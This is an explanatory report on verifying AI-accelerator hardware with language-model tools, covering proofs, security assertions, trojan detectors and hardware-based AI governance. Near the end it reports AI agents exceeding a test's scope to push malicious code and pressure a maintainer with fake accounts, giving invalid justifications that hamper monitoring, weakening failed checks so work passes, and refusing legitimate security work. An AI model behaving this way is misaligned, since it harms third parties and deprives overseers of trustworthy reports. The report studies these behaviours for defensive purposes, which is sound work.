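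Requiring a proof barely changed the pass rate on the sound problems. The researchers think the model alone did so well partly because it had seen these benchmarks in training. Adding the expected behaviour to the prompts raised the stepwise system's total from 201 to 204, which suggests that a few of the original contracts misstated the problem.

The defective problems are more informative. In nine of them, the description and the testbench require contradictory behaviour. The researchers generated five designs for each, and none passed the testbench, which is the right outcome for designs that follow the description. MAGE passed eight of the nine when it had access to the testbench, which it could do only by departing from the description. But the stepwise system also passed six once its prompts included the behaviour the testbench required. Those designs also had valid proofs, but the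 proofs were of contracts that contradicted the original description.

For each ambiguous problem, at least two of the five designs behaved differently, although each satisfied its contract. Comparing proved designs could be a practical way to find gaps in a specification, because an engineer can look at an input for which two designs give different outputs and decide which is right. However, the researchers had asked the model to vary its designs, and they don't report how often designs for the sound problems also differed. One of the eight ambiguous problems is `pulse_detect`, so its description may partly explain the late output in both of Kong and colleagues' designs.

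Faulty testbenches were the hardest defect to detect, because reading the specification does not reveal them. Some rejected even the benchmark's own reference design. In others, whether a design passed depended on the order in which the simulator handled simultaneous events.

### How large a design the tools can handle

The problems in that study are small. Su and colleagues ran 222 checks of whether three simple RISC-V processor cores, of 1,325 to 3,161 lines, follow the instruction set. Conventional engines proved 146 of them within five hours each. The researchers then had ChatGPT-5.2 suggest helper assertions for the other 76.

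| Core | Checks | Left by conventional engines | Proved with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 85 | 38 | 38 |
| SERV | 42 | 33 | 0 |

One of the PicoRV32 proofs finished only after the time limit. The PicoRV32 results also depend on replacing multiplication and division with simpler operations. With the real operations, all eight checks timed out. SERV processes numbers one bit at a time, so a single instruction takes many ticks, and the shortest counterexample to a wrong helper can be close to 100 ticks long.

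These cores are tiny compared with an AI chip, and expert-built engines have limits too. Together, the entrants in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition left 46 of the cases unsolved. For a buyer, an undetermined assertion is an open question, even if the tool found no error within its bound. For example, if the memory first refreshes after 1,000 ticks, a search of the first 100 will not reach the late answer.

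Proof assistants can avoid some of these limits, because a proof can cover every size of a design at once. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Lean proofs for 63 adjustable designs, such as adders of any width. It completed all 63, while the older Haiku 4.5 completed 31. The designs averaged only 43 lines, but the system also verified the multipliers and dividers of two open-source processors, XiangShan and Rocket, whereas Su and colleagues' bit-level engine had failed on multiplication and division.

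The proofs apply to a Lean translation of each design, which the researchers checked against the original only by simulation at small bit widths. The agent also saw this translation when it wrote the formal specification, so it could have copied an error from it into the specification.

### Whole processors and AI accelerators

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026) presents the most ambitious proof of a processor so far. Out-of-order cores run instructions in a different order from the program when that saves time, which makes errors likely when several cores share memory. Lee and Kang proved in Rocq that, for any program and any number of cores, their design behaves only in ways that a formal version of the RISC-V instruction set allows.

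Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof. They could freely change intermediate steps but needed approval to change the design or the specification. One agent found an error in an intermediate specification. Another placed certain memory writes too late in the formal instruction set. The design can make those writes visible sooner, and the researchers had to suggest a better approach. The proof leaves out caches, register renaming and the ability to execute several instructions at once, all common in fast processors. Lee and Kang tested the generated hardware code with the official RISC-V suite.

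In five weeks, one person on Hickey's project directed a group of Claude agents that produced a small RISC-V chip and submitted it to a shared manufacturing run. No human wrote any RTL or reviewed any proof. In the first submitted version, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (31.9%) came from Lean descriptions that the kernel had checked. The other 614 came from RTL that agents wrote directly. An equivalence check can show that the netlist matches this RTL, but not that the RTL is correct. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chips in May 2027, so nobody has tested one yet.

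Work on AI accelerators is at an earlier stage. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) found only one framework with open formal descriptions of such hardware, covering three accelerators. Accelerators' regular structure makes some proofs fast. In *TensorLift* (2026), a proof for one processing element took about 25 milliseconds and applied to a grid of identical elements of any size. But the proof shows only that the RTL agrees with a description of the instructions that TensorLift extracts from that same RTL, so an error in the RTL would appear in the description too. The researchers tested pooling and convolution, two common neural-network operations, but gave no proofs for them.

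The largest such project for a commercial AI chip concerns Amazon's Trainium. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean that model the chip's instructions, translate programs for it, and simulate them. The long-term goal is a compiler proven to preserve the meaning of every program. The proof would still assume that the chip carries out its instructions correctly.

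## Checking the security properties of an AI accelerator

A chip can carry out every instruction correctly and still let one program read another's secrets. Functional verification, which checks that a design does what its specification requires, can therefore miss security flaws. Security verification checks that forbidden events cannot happen, such as an encryption key appearing on an output that ordinary software can read.

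Suppose the memory with the four-cycle rule holds such a key, and only the encryption unit should be able to read it. The memory returns the key within four cycles to any block that requests it, so every functional test passes. No tool will flag this unless someone has written down the rule that other blocks must not get the key. Guo, Ayalasomayajula and colleagues (2025) add in *SVAgent* that functional errors usually show up in normal operation, whereas a leak or a way around a permission may stay invisible until particular conditions occur.

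Mutation testing and formal core coverage don't reveal a missing rule of this kind. Mutation testing alters existing code, and a missing access check has no code to alter. Formal core coverage measures how much of the existing design the proofs depend on, so it could reach 100% for a memory that has no access check.

### Deciding what to protect

Security engineers start with a list of assets, the things an attacker might want to read, change or disable. They decide whether each asset needs confidentiality (only the right parties can read it), integrity (only the right parties can change it) or availability (it keeps working). On an AI accelerator, the assets include the trained model's weights, the data it is processing and the registers that control the hardware. The engineers then write a threat model, which describes who might attack an asset, by what route and with what effect. They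 write tests and assertions last, so an asset missing from the list usually has no checks.

According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), engineers have mostly drawn up these lists of assets by hand, and many automated methods need a person to supply the first few. If engineers identify an asset late, they may have to fix its protection after manufacture, which costs far more.

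The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, helps engineers think of threats they might otherwise overlook. In version 4.19, MITRE's *CWE VIEW* for hardware design listed 110 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, in categories such as access control and the integration of separate blocks. MITRE released version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, according to its *News & Events* (2026).

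MITRE's *CWE-1220*, the entry for access controls that are too coarse, gives an example with an encryption key. The encryption unit needs to read the key and trusted firmware needs to write it, but a single setting controls both kinds of access, so each can read and write the key. Separate settings for reading and writing fix the problem.

An entry like this describes a type of mistake, so someone still has to work out which registers on a particular chip hold a key and who may read them. The catalogue also doesn't cover types of weakness that nobody has recognised yet.

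### Five stages on Nvidia's open-source accelerator

NVDLA is Nvidia's open-source accelerator design for running trained neural networks, mainly in connected devices rather than data centres. Another processor controls it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware Architectural Specification*, that processor sends the settings for one layer of the network over a configuration bus, starts the accelerator and waits for a signal that the layer is finished.

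In an April 2026 case study, Hasan and colleagues used an automated system of AI agents to analyse the block where these settings enter. The block receives each request, uses the address to work out which of the accelerator's units it is for, and forwards it.

The agents first listed five assets: the handshake that accepts a request, the data to write, the signal that marks a request as a write, the logic that decodes addresses, and the connection to one of the memory interfaces. They marked each one for integrity, availability or both, and none for confidentiality. The model's weights aren't on the list because they are in memory outside the block, but Hasan and colleagues point out that someone who controls the units connected to memory could expose or redirect them.

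In the threat model, an untrusted requester learns the accelerator's addresses and sends its own reads and writes. Each 50-bit request contains a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data and two flag bits, none of which identifies the sender or its privilege level. The accelerator's ready signal is also permanently on, so it accepts every request.

The agents classified this threat as CWE-1220, but CWE-1262, improper access control for a register interface, fits better. CWE-1220 covers access controls that exist but are too broad, and this block has none. The agents had assigned both entries to the same four assets. CWE-1262 is also one of the 11 entries on the main list in MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025), and CWE-1220 is not. The tests would probably have been the same under either label, but a reviewer who looked up CWE-1220 would find advice on reviewing an access policy,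 which this block doesn't have.

The test plan had five parts:

- one write to a memory interface
- three writes to other units connected to memory
- one read
- a scan of 18 addresses, one of which belongs to no unit
- eight writes in quick succession

In simulation, 30 of the 31 transactions reached one of the accelerator's units, and the testbench flagged each as a security violation. The block also accepted the remaining transaction, which was addressed to no unit, but sent it to an internal dummy that the testbench didn't monitor.

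Finally, the agents recommended three remedies. The chip's designers could filter requests before they reach the block, add the sender's identity or privilege to each request, or turn on the ready signal only after an authorisation check.

### Whether the missing check matters

Hasan and colleagues conclude only that the block, viewed alone, accepts and forwards the tested requests without a local privilege check. They don't claim that every chip with NVDLA is open to attack, because that depends on what else is on the chip and who can reach the configuration bus.

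The conclusion is sound, but the simulation adds little support for it. The ready signal is always on and requests carry no privilege information, so the block was bound to forward every request with a valid address. More tests would have given the same result, and 30 out of 31 shouldn't be read as a failure rate.

The tests also couldn't distinguish an attack from normal use. A test's description said its request was unprivileged, but nothing in the request marked it as unprivileged. A legitimate processor writing the same value to the same address would have produced the same signals, and a functional testbench would have counted those 30 forwarded requests as passes.

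Nvidia's specification describes the configuration bus as intentionally very simple and leaves the choice of controller to the chip's designers. Some designers connect the main processor to the bus, and others connect a small dedicated processor. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025), for example, describes a chip in which a small RISC-V core controls the accelerator over a system bus. The missing check is harmless if such a core runs only the manufacturer's firmware and nothing else can reach the bus, but it is a serious weakness if the core also runs customers' programs and nothing stops them from addressing the accelerator directly. The 30 forwarded requests are consistent with both cases.

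An IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory addresses a device can reach, may add a second layer of protection. According to Nvidia's *NVDLA Primer*, the main processor remains responsible for setting up the accelerator's memory access through an IOMMU where necessary. The IOMMU could stop a hijacked accelerator from reading another program's memory, but it wouldn't protect the model's weights, because the accelerator has to be able to read those.

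NVDLA is safe if only trusted senders can reach its configuration bus. As with an unproved assumption in a formal proof, someone has to show that this is true of the rest of the chip. An engineer would need to list every component that can send a request, identify which can run untrusted code, and prove that those components cannot reach the bus without passing a check. AI agents could do much of this, but they would need the whole chip's design, and a person would have to decide whom to trust. The same work is necessary for any block with sensitive registers, including one that reports on or restricts how an AI chip is used.

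The best remedy also depends on the rest of the chip. Filtering requests before they arrive leaves NVDLA unchanged, and works if the surrounding bus already identifies the sender of each request. Making the ready signal conditional requires supplying the block with that information. A request transfers only when the ready signal is on, so with this remedy an unauthorised request could wait at the front of the queue forever and hold up the legitimate ones behind it. The case study only recommends these remedies, so they would need their own tests.

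### Systems that write security assertions

Several other systems, including SVAgent, *PALM* (Afsharmazayejani and Tan, 2026) and *LASSO* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues), use language models to turn security requirements into assertions for a formal tool. These three used models that are now old.

| System | Designs tested | Quality of the assertions | Bugs found | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
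| PALM | 22 | 45% proved in the best version | Not tested | Security rules, a template for each rule, a simple helper design |
| LASSO | 8 blocks | 348 correct, from 450 proposed properties | 5, in a separate design | A specification file with assets, threat models, some corrections |
| SVAgent | 12 for accuracy, nearly 500 in all | Logic scores of 76 to 100 out of 100 with GPT-4 | Not reported | Threat models, with 500–700 lines of prompts for each |

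PALM is the most useful of the three for seeing where a language model helps. Writing a security assertion takes two steps, finding the module and signals that a rule refers to and then writing the assertion itself. Afsharmazayejani and Tan tried a language model and a conventional program at each step, on 60 combinations of a design and a rule. JasperGold proved 27 of the 60 when the conventional program found the signals and the model wrote the assertions, 25 when the program did both steps, and 16 when the same model did both. The model therefore added only two proofs to what the conventional program could do alone, although it also made far fewer syntax errors.

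All 22 designs were correct, so Afsharmazayejani and Tan treated a failed proof as a sign that the assertion was wrong. Because none of the designs had a bug, the experiment gives no evidence on whether the other assertions would catch one.

LASSO keeps adding assertions until coverage reaches a threshold, which was 80% in these tests. That helps explain why formal core coverage was between 80% and 92% on all eight blocks, far above the 36.2% average in *HierSVA*, where each model had only one attempt. High coverage doesn't mean the assertions address an attack. Two of the eight blocks are signal-processing filters, and assertions can depend on most of a filter's arithmetic without protecting any secret.

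LASSO also has the model judge whether a property is vacuous, using nine theorems from the research literature. Several of these theorems concern how much computing a vacuity check requires, so they are little help in carrying one out. A formal tool's vacuity check would be more dependable.

Of the three systems, only LASSO has a detection result. It found five bugs in a deliberately faulty version of OpenTitan used in a 2024 hardware security competition. One bug let software read back a secret key for authenticating messages, and LASSO's assertion required any read of the key's addresses to return zero. Another made a serial port report parity errors even when parity checking was off, which is closer to an ordinary functional error. Ankireddy and colleagues don't say how many bugs LASSO missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated. They had to add information about assets and threats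 to the prompts to get these assertions.

In SVAgent, an engineer breaks each type of threat into an average of between 7 and 12 small questions, such as which signal is the clock and which states a controller can be in. The model answers them in order, and its last answer is the assertion. The engineer can reuse the questions on every design, which saves a lot of work when there are hundreds. All five models scored 100 on assertions about how a controller moves between states, for which a conventional program had already extracted the information. They scored between 76 and 82 on information leakage, the threat most relevant to keys and model weights. These scores measure whether the assertions were written correctly, not how many leaks they caught.

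The parts that people supply can also be wrong. One of PALM's rules is that the output of an RSA encryption circuit must differ from the message. RSA raises the message to a power and keeps the remainder after a division, so the message 1 always encrypts to 1. A faithful translation of the rule could therefore fail on a correct circuit. One of LASSO's prompts contains an example assertion meant to check that secret data stays at zero during a reset. By the usual naming convention, the reset signal in that example is off during a reset and on otherwise, so the assertion applies only outside resets. A model that learned from the example could repeat the mistake in every block.

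Probably none of the three systems would have raised the question about NVDLA's configuration bus on its own. PALM's rules cover encryption and state machines, and none of SVAgent's four threat types covers who may write to a register. LASSO might have covered it if someone had listed the configuration registers as assets and described an untrusted requester. Hasan and colleagues' agents wrote the asset list and the threat model themselves, but the researchers had chosen which block to examine, and the agents couldn't tell from that block alone who can reach it.

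## Looking for deliberate tampering in a design

A hardware trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip, whereas nobody left NVDLA's configuration bus open to cause harm. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a trojan into a trigger, which keeps it inactive until some condition occurs, and a payload, which then does the damage. The payload might change the chip's results, leak information, stop the chip from working or slow it down. A software patch can't remove a trojan from finished silicon, so the maker would have to recall and replace the chips, as Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) point out in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*.

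### Who could add one

*SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) lists outside suppliers of design blocks, rogue employees and the factory as possible culprits, and *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adds untrusted design tools. Most large chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, license blocks from suppliers around the world, and a licensed block could arrive with a trojan already in it. A factory could also tamper with a chip during manufacture, and no check of the design files would show that.

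Language models that write RTL are now also a possible source of tampering. An attacker may have manipulated the model, or the model may act against its users' wishes on its own. An AI agent supplies design code as an outside vendor does, but it often has an employee's access to the project's files and tools.

The detection research offers very little public evidence of real tampering. Whitten and colleagues used synthetic trojans and write that tests on deployed designs must wait for suitable datasets. The other detection studies discussed here also used trojans made for research or a contest. None of these studies can show how common trojans are in commercial chips, and a detector's score measures only how well it finds the kind of trojan that researchers make.

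### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A trojan adds behaviour that isn't in any specification, so no test checks for it. If the memory with the four-cycle rule also released its encryption key under some rare condition, it would still pass the regression tests, and the proof of the four-cycle rule would still be valid.

A random test might still set off the trojan by luck. If each test has a probability p of meeting the condition, the chance that at least one of N independent tests meets it is

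P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Whitten and colleagues write that a trojan's condition is often as rare as one state in 2⁶⁴. A trillion random tests would have a chance of about 10¹² / 2⁶⁴, or one in 18 million, of meeting such a condition. Even if a test meets it, the scoreboard will miss the trojan unless it compares the signal that the payload changes. OpenTitan's PWM scoreboard never measured the phase of a pulse, so it would have missed a change of phase.

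A high mutation score doesn't help much either, because it measures how well the tests check required behaviour. Coverage is slightly more useful, because code that no test has run deserves a closer look. But big designs contain plenty of legitimate code that no test has run.

Formal verification works better for rare conditions. It can find the leak, however unlikely, if the tool finishes and someone has written a rule that forbids the leak.

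Equivalence checking doesn't need a rule if the team has a version of the design it trusts. It would expose a trojan that a synthesis tool added to the netlist, but not one that was already in the RTL. Most detection research is about this harder case, in which no trusted version exists.

### Detectors that read the code

A detector can scan a design for parts that resemble known trojans before any trojan acts. Researchers need many examples to train such a detector. Xiao, Wang and colleagues started from about 4,000 clean Verilog designs and had GPT-4.1 write four versions of each, one per payload type. After validation they had more than 17,000 designs with trojans.

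The detector uses a language model trained on RTL to convert each module into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simpler program then learns to use these lists to separate clean modules from those containing trojans. On test modules, the best versions had an F1 score of 0.99 and caught 99% of the trojans. The system also ranks individual lines by how suspicious they are. The real trojan lines consistently appeared in the top 3–5%, so a reviewer would have much less to read.

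About 80% of the modules contained a trojan, which makes the 0.99 less impressive. A detector that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.89. TrojanSAINT, one of the older methods in the comparison, scored 0.88.

Most modules in a real chip are clean, whereas about 80% of the test modules contain a trojan. Out of 1,000 test modules, a detector with 99% recall and 99% precision would find 792 of the 800 with trojans and falsely flag 8 of the 200 clean ones, or 4%. If a real chip had 1,000 modules and only one contained a trojan, the same detector would probably find it but would also flag about 40 clean modules. An engineer could check 41 modules, so the detector would still be useful, but any single alarm would almost certainly be false.

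There are also reasons to expect worse results on a real chip. The modules averaged only about 110 lines. The researchers wanted GPT-4.1 to give each trojan a clear malicious pattern, which a real attacker would try to avoid. They don't say whether they kept all versions of a design together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the detector may have trained on near-copies of the test modules.

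GPT-4.1 edited every module with a trojan and none of the clean ones, so the detector could have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style, even though the researchers removed revealing comments and variable names. If it did, it might raise false alarms throughout a chip whose RTL a language model wrote, and miss a trojan that a person wrote.

GPT-4o, a general model, did fairly well without any of this training. It caught 94% of the trojans when the researchers simply asked whether each module contained one. A newer model might do better, but it would face the same false alarm problem.

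### Detectors that use circuit graphs

Other detectors treat the design as a graph, with gates or wires as points and their connections as lines. A graph neural network, a type of model made for such data, then classifies each point based on its surroundings. Mahfuz and colleagues tested their version, SALTY, on 16 netlists from Trust-Hub, the standard public collection of circuits with trojans. It correctly flagged an average of 98.47% of the trojan wires and wrongly flagged 1.86% of the others.

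These averages combine two groups of circuits with different results. Half of the 16 netlists are versions of one small serial port, and on those SALTY flagged between 1.7% and 5.4% of the clean wires. On the eight larger netlists it flagged at most 0.3%.

Mahfuz and colleagues tested SALTY more strictly than most, leaving every version of a circuit out of the training data when they tested on that circuit. Of the seven earlier methods they compared it with, five had been trained on other versions of the test circuits, and SALTY still caught more. However, its result depends heavily on how much of a wire's surroundings it analyses. With a neighbourhood size of 7 it caught 98.47%, but with 5 it caught 70.45% and with 10 it caught 90.71%. The researchers chose 7 because it worked best on these same circuits, but a company checking a new design wouldn't know which setting was best.

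Thorat and colleagues argue that earlier graph methods do poorly on larger designs because they were trained on small ones. Their system handles designs as large as RISC-V processors and had 98.66% precision and 92.30% recall, but on a dataset they made themselves. Nearly every team uses different data and counts different things (modules, wires or gates), so readers can't use these percentages to rank the methods.

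### A contest with hidden designs

For a 2025 contest, Cadence published ten types of trojan and 30 example netlists, then tested the entries on 60 hidden netlists, of which 40 contained a trojan and 20 were clean. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, report that the top five teams were good at locating trojans, with an average F1 score of 0.886, but raised false alarms on 30% of the clean netlists.

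Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better by using hand-written rules to look for the circuit patterns left by each published type of trojan. Their program checked all 60 netlists in under a minute. Its F1 score for locating trojans was 0.957, and it cleared 19 of the 20 clean netlists. Every team in the contest had also misjudged the remaining one.

Much like antivirus signatures, the rules are fast and dependable for known trojans. The hidden netlists contained only variations on the ten published types, so the result gives no evidence that the rules would find other types.

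The researchers also trained a small language model for comparison, and it located trojans poorly, with an F1 score of 0.254. About four in five of the gates it flagged were clean. The model had only 25 million parameters and was trained on only 30 netlists, so this is weak evidence about what today's much larger models could do.

### Results on unfamiliar designs

Anyone checking a new AI chip needs a detector that works on circuits it has never seen. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *TrojanLoC*, measured how much of a detector's typical score comes from familiarity with the test circuits.

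Some host circuits in Trust-Hub appear in several files that differ mainly in the trojan. In the four families with more than one version, all but two of 46,628 clean gates had the same name as a gate in another version. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test set, the detector has already trained on nearly all of the test circuit except the trojan.

The researchers kept the detectors and the 16 netlists the same and changed only which gates they left out of training. The table shows the results for random forest and XGBoost, two common methods that combine many small decision trees. False alarms are per 1,000 clean gates.

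| Left out of training | Random forest: trojan gates caught | False alarms | XGBoost: trojan gates caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 85.4% | 0.6 | 93.7% | 1.1 |
| One whole netlist | 57.4% | 1.1 | 72.8% | 2.4 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 39.1% | 3.1 | 54.9% | 7.4 |

Random forest caught fewer than half as many trojan gates on an unfamiliar host circuit than on a familiar one, and it raised about five times as many false alarms. Its F1 score fell from 0.914 to 0.460. Results also varied widely between families, with both methods catching more than 90% of the trojan gates in one family and no more than 20% in another.

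Xiao and colleagues had only five families, so they don't claim that the drop would be the same elsewhere. Scores fell in all five, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16. Whitten and colleagues found an even steeper drop with a detector that uses only five measurements per gate. Its F1 score was 0.568 when they split the gates at random and 0.033 when they held out whole families.

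Catching 39% of the gates can still be useful, because an engineer may need only one correct alarm to find a whole trojan. The trojans in the 16 netlists averaged about 21 gates each. But the engineer has to recognise the correct alarm among the false ones. Whitten and colleagues' detector raised 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates even on familiar circuits. At that rate, a block with a million gates would produce about 4,700 false alarms.

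Explanations of a detector's decisions could help engineers sort these alarms, but the usual tools for producing them don't agree well. Whitten and colleagues compared two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, which rank the measurements that led to a decision. The average correlation between their rankings for the same gate was only 0.30. A detector could instead show engineers the most similar gates in its training data, which would at least give them actual circuits to compare.

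SALTY is the main exception to these poor results, since it caught nearly all the trojan wires in families it hadn't trained on. Whitten and colleagues think methods like it should carry over better to new circuits because they use much more detail about each gate's surroundings. They may be right, but one of SALTY's settings was chosen on the test circuits, so it needs an independent trial on new designs before anyone relies on its figures. A buyer whose vendor reports a detection rate should ask whether the test left out every version of the circuits used in training, and how many false alarms there were per 1,000 gates.

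### Manipulated models

All of these tests used trojans fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the detector. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) surveys studies in which researchers used language models to produce trojans that existing checks missed. It also covers work showing that attackers can manipulate code-writing models through their training data.

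A clean detector result is therefore weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't tampered with the design, and the history of the model that wrote the RTL matters as much as that of any other supplier. If an attacker controls that model, using it to review its own code would be pointless, because the attacker would also control the review. Knechtel and colleagues describe machine unlearning as a possible remedy. It has removed planted behaviour from models without ruining their ability to write Verilog, but someone has to suspect the behaviour before it can be removed.

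They also report that some models refuse legitimate security work when the request contains words such as "trojan". A team that plans to use a model as a reviewer should check that it will accept such requests.

### Whether a model might tamper unprompted

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents can hack. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model instead targeted real people outside the test by submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

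Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access during the test and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 separate instances of such behavior by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed the problem after seeing unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

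AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

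These reports concern ordinary software, and none describes a model tampering with a chip design. The model was also doing a hacking exercise, so malicious code was much closer to its assigned task than it would be for an agent writing a memory controller. The incident does show that a current model can try to slip malicious code into someone else's project without being told to. The same behaviour is therefore possible in chip design, but the incident gives little indication of how likely it is.

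Another AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, is closer to everyday engineering. It tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, which are older than Mythos 5. The result is somewhat reassuring about routine coding work, but it can't rule out rare sabotage or sabotage by newer models.

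For now, deliberate tampering is less well documented in verification than agents weakening a check to get their work accepted, as several models did when they revised failed assertions. Some precautions help against both. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can make models harder to monitor, so a reviewer shouldn't accept logic just because the agent has explained it. If an agent was asked to make a block smaller or faster without changing what it does, an equivalence check against the earlier version, run with a tool the agent can't alter, would expose any change in the block's logical behaviour, whatever the motive. New RTL has no earlier version to compare against, but a reviewer can require the agent to link each part of the design to the sentence in the specification that calls for it, and then examine any part without one.

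## What hardware-based AI governance needs from chip verification

Some governments and researchers want to use hardware-enabled mechanisms to help enforce rules on AI. These are functions built into an AI chip, or into the parts around it, that report on or restrict the chip's use. Errors in these functions are less likely to be discovered after the chip is sold. Buyers of ordinary processors complain when the processors don't work, but the owner of a chip with a usage limit may benefit from an error in the limit and then has no reason to report it.

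*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these mechanisms, drawing on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It explains what each one is for and lists tamper resistance and privacy among the open problems. We can only infer how likely AI-written checks are to miss an error in one of these mechanisms, because the studies of generated tests and assertions used ordinary parts such as memories, processors and bus controllers.

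### The four mechanisms

Location reporting is the closest to general use. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips, and a chip that could prove its location would let its owner show that it is still in a permitted country. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

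distance ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the time until the reply arrives and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust one available. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the centre puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

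The location check works only if the reply comes from the chip it names and answers the message the server just sent. If a design error breaks either condition, a false report looks just like a true one. An error that only slows the reply does less harm. Each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 15 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. The server may then fail to confirm that a lawful owner's chip is in the right country, and inspectors may visit the owner.

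A chip could also report how much computation it has done. O'Gara and colleagues mention a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reported total must equal the number of operations the chip performed, and the report must reveal nothing else about the model or its data. A counter that misses one operation in ten would report a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.99 × 10²⁶, just under the threshold. Overcounting could make a law-abiding developer appear to have broken the rule.

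Ordinary tests can miss such errors. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and its designer gives the counter 64 bits, enough to count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The counter would wrap around to zero after about five hours. A test as long as OpenTitan's basic PWM test would cover about 0.05 milliseconds on a chip with a billion clock ticks per second, so it would end long before then. Proof by induction would find the error, but only if someone had written an assertion that the total is right. The tool would then consider every state in which the total has been right so far, including one with the counter almost full.

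Training a leading model takes a very large number of accelerators exchanging data at high speed, and limits on how chips are connected rely on this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips. An outsider could then confirm which chips make up a cluster, and a regulator could cap its size. For this to work, a chip must exchange data at high speed only with the chips authorised to join it. If that restriction fails, a cluster can exceed the cap while reporting a smaller size. The opposite error, rejecting a legitimate replacement for a broken chip, could hold up a training run on thousands of others. The same encryption can protect a model's weights as they move between chips, so a mistake might also expose the weights.

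With offline licensing, a chip performs certain operations only if it holds a valid licence, which it checks cryptographically. At least two assertions are necessary:

```
run |-> licensed
start && licensed |-> ##[1:4] run
```

The first assertion requires a licence whenever the chip runs, so a chip that never runs satisfies it. A chip with no lock satisfies the second, which requires a licensed chip to start within four cycles. A language model that writes assertions from a list of threats could easily produce only the first, because locking out a paying customer isn't an attack. Both assertions also assume that the `licensed` signal is correct. If the logic behind it handles expiry dates incorrectly, both proofs can succeed on a chip that refuses valid licences or accepts expired ones.

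### Reports and locks

A false alarm can do more harm when a governance function switches chips off than when it only reports, because the shutdown takes effect before anyone can investigate. If 100,000 chips check in once a day and the check wrongly flags one in 10,000, a reporting function gives inspectors ten false alarms a day. A function that switches chips off stops ten lawful chips a day, and each shutdown may interrupt work that depends on many other chips.

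Those ten errors are at least scattered, but a design error is present in every chip made from the design. A licence check that fails on a particular date would fail on all of them that day. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker verification for a function that only reports than for one that can disable a chip, especially if inspectors follow up the reports.

### A separate processor beside the AI chip

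An accelerator that reports on itself is hard for outsiders to check because its design is very large and proprietary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which separate hardware with an open design does the reporting. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show that someone has tampered with it. To guarantee that future use follows the rules, it also has to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around them. A false alarm would then destroy a working chip, and one of Petrie and Aarne's 25 requirements for the system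 is that false positives be rare.

The system's rules can change after manufacture if enough of the parties named in advance approve. One of the most important properties to prove is therefore that no update takes effect without the required approvals. Each new rule is also new software that needs its own verification, however well the engineers verified the hardware.

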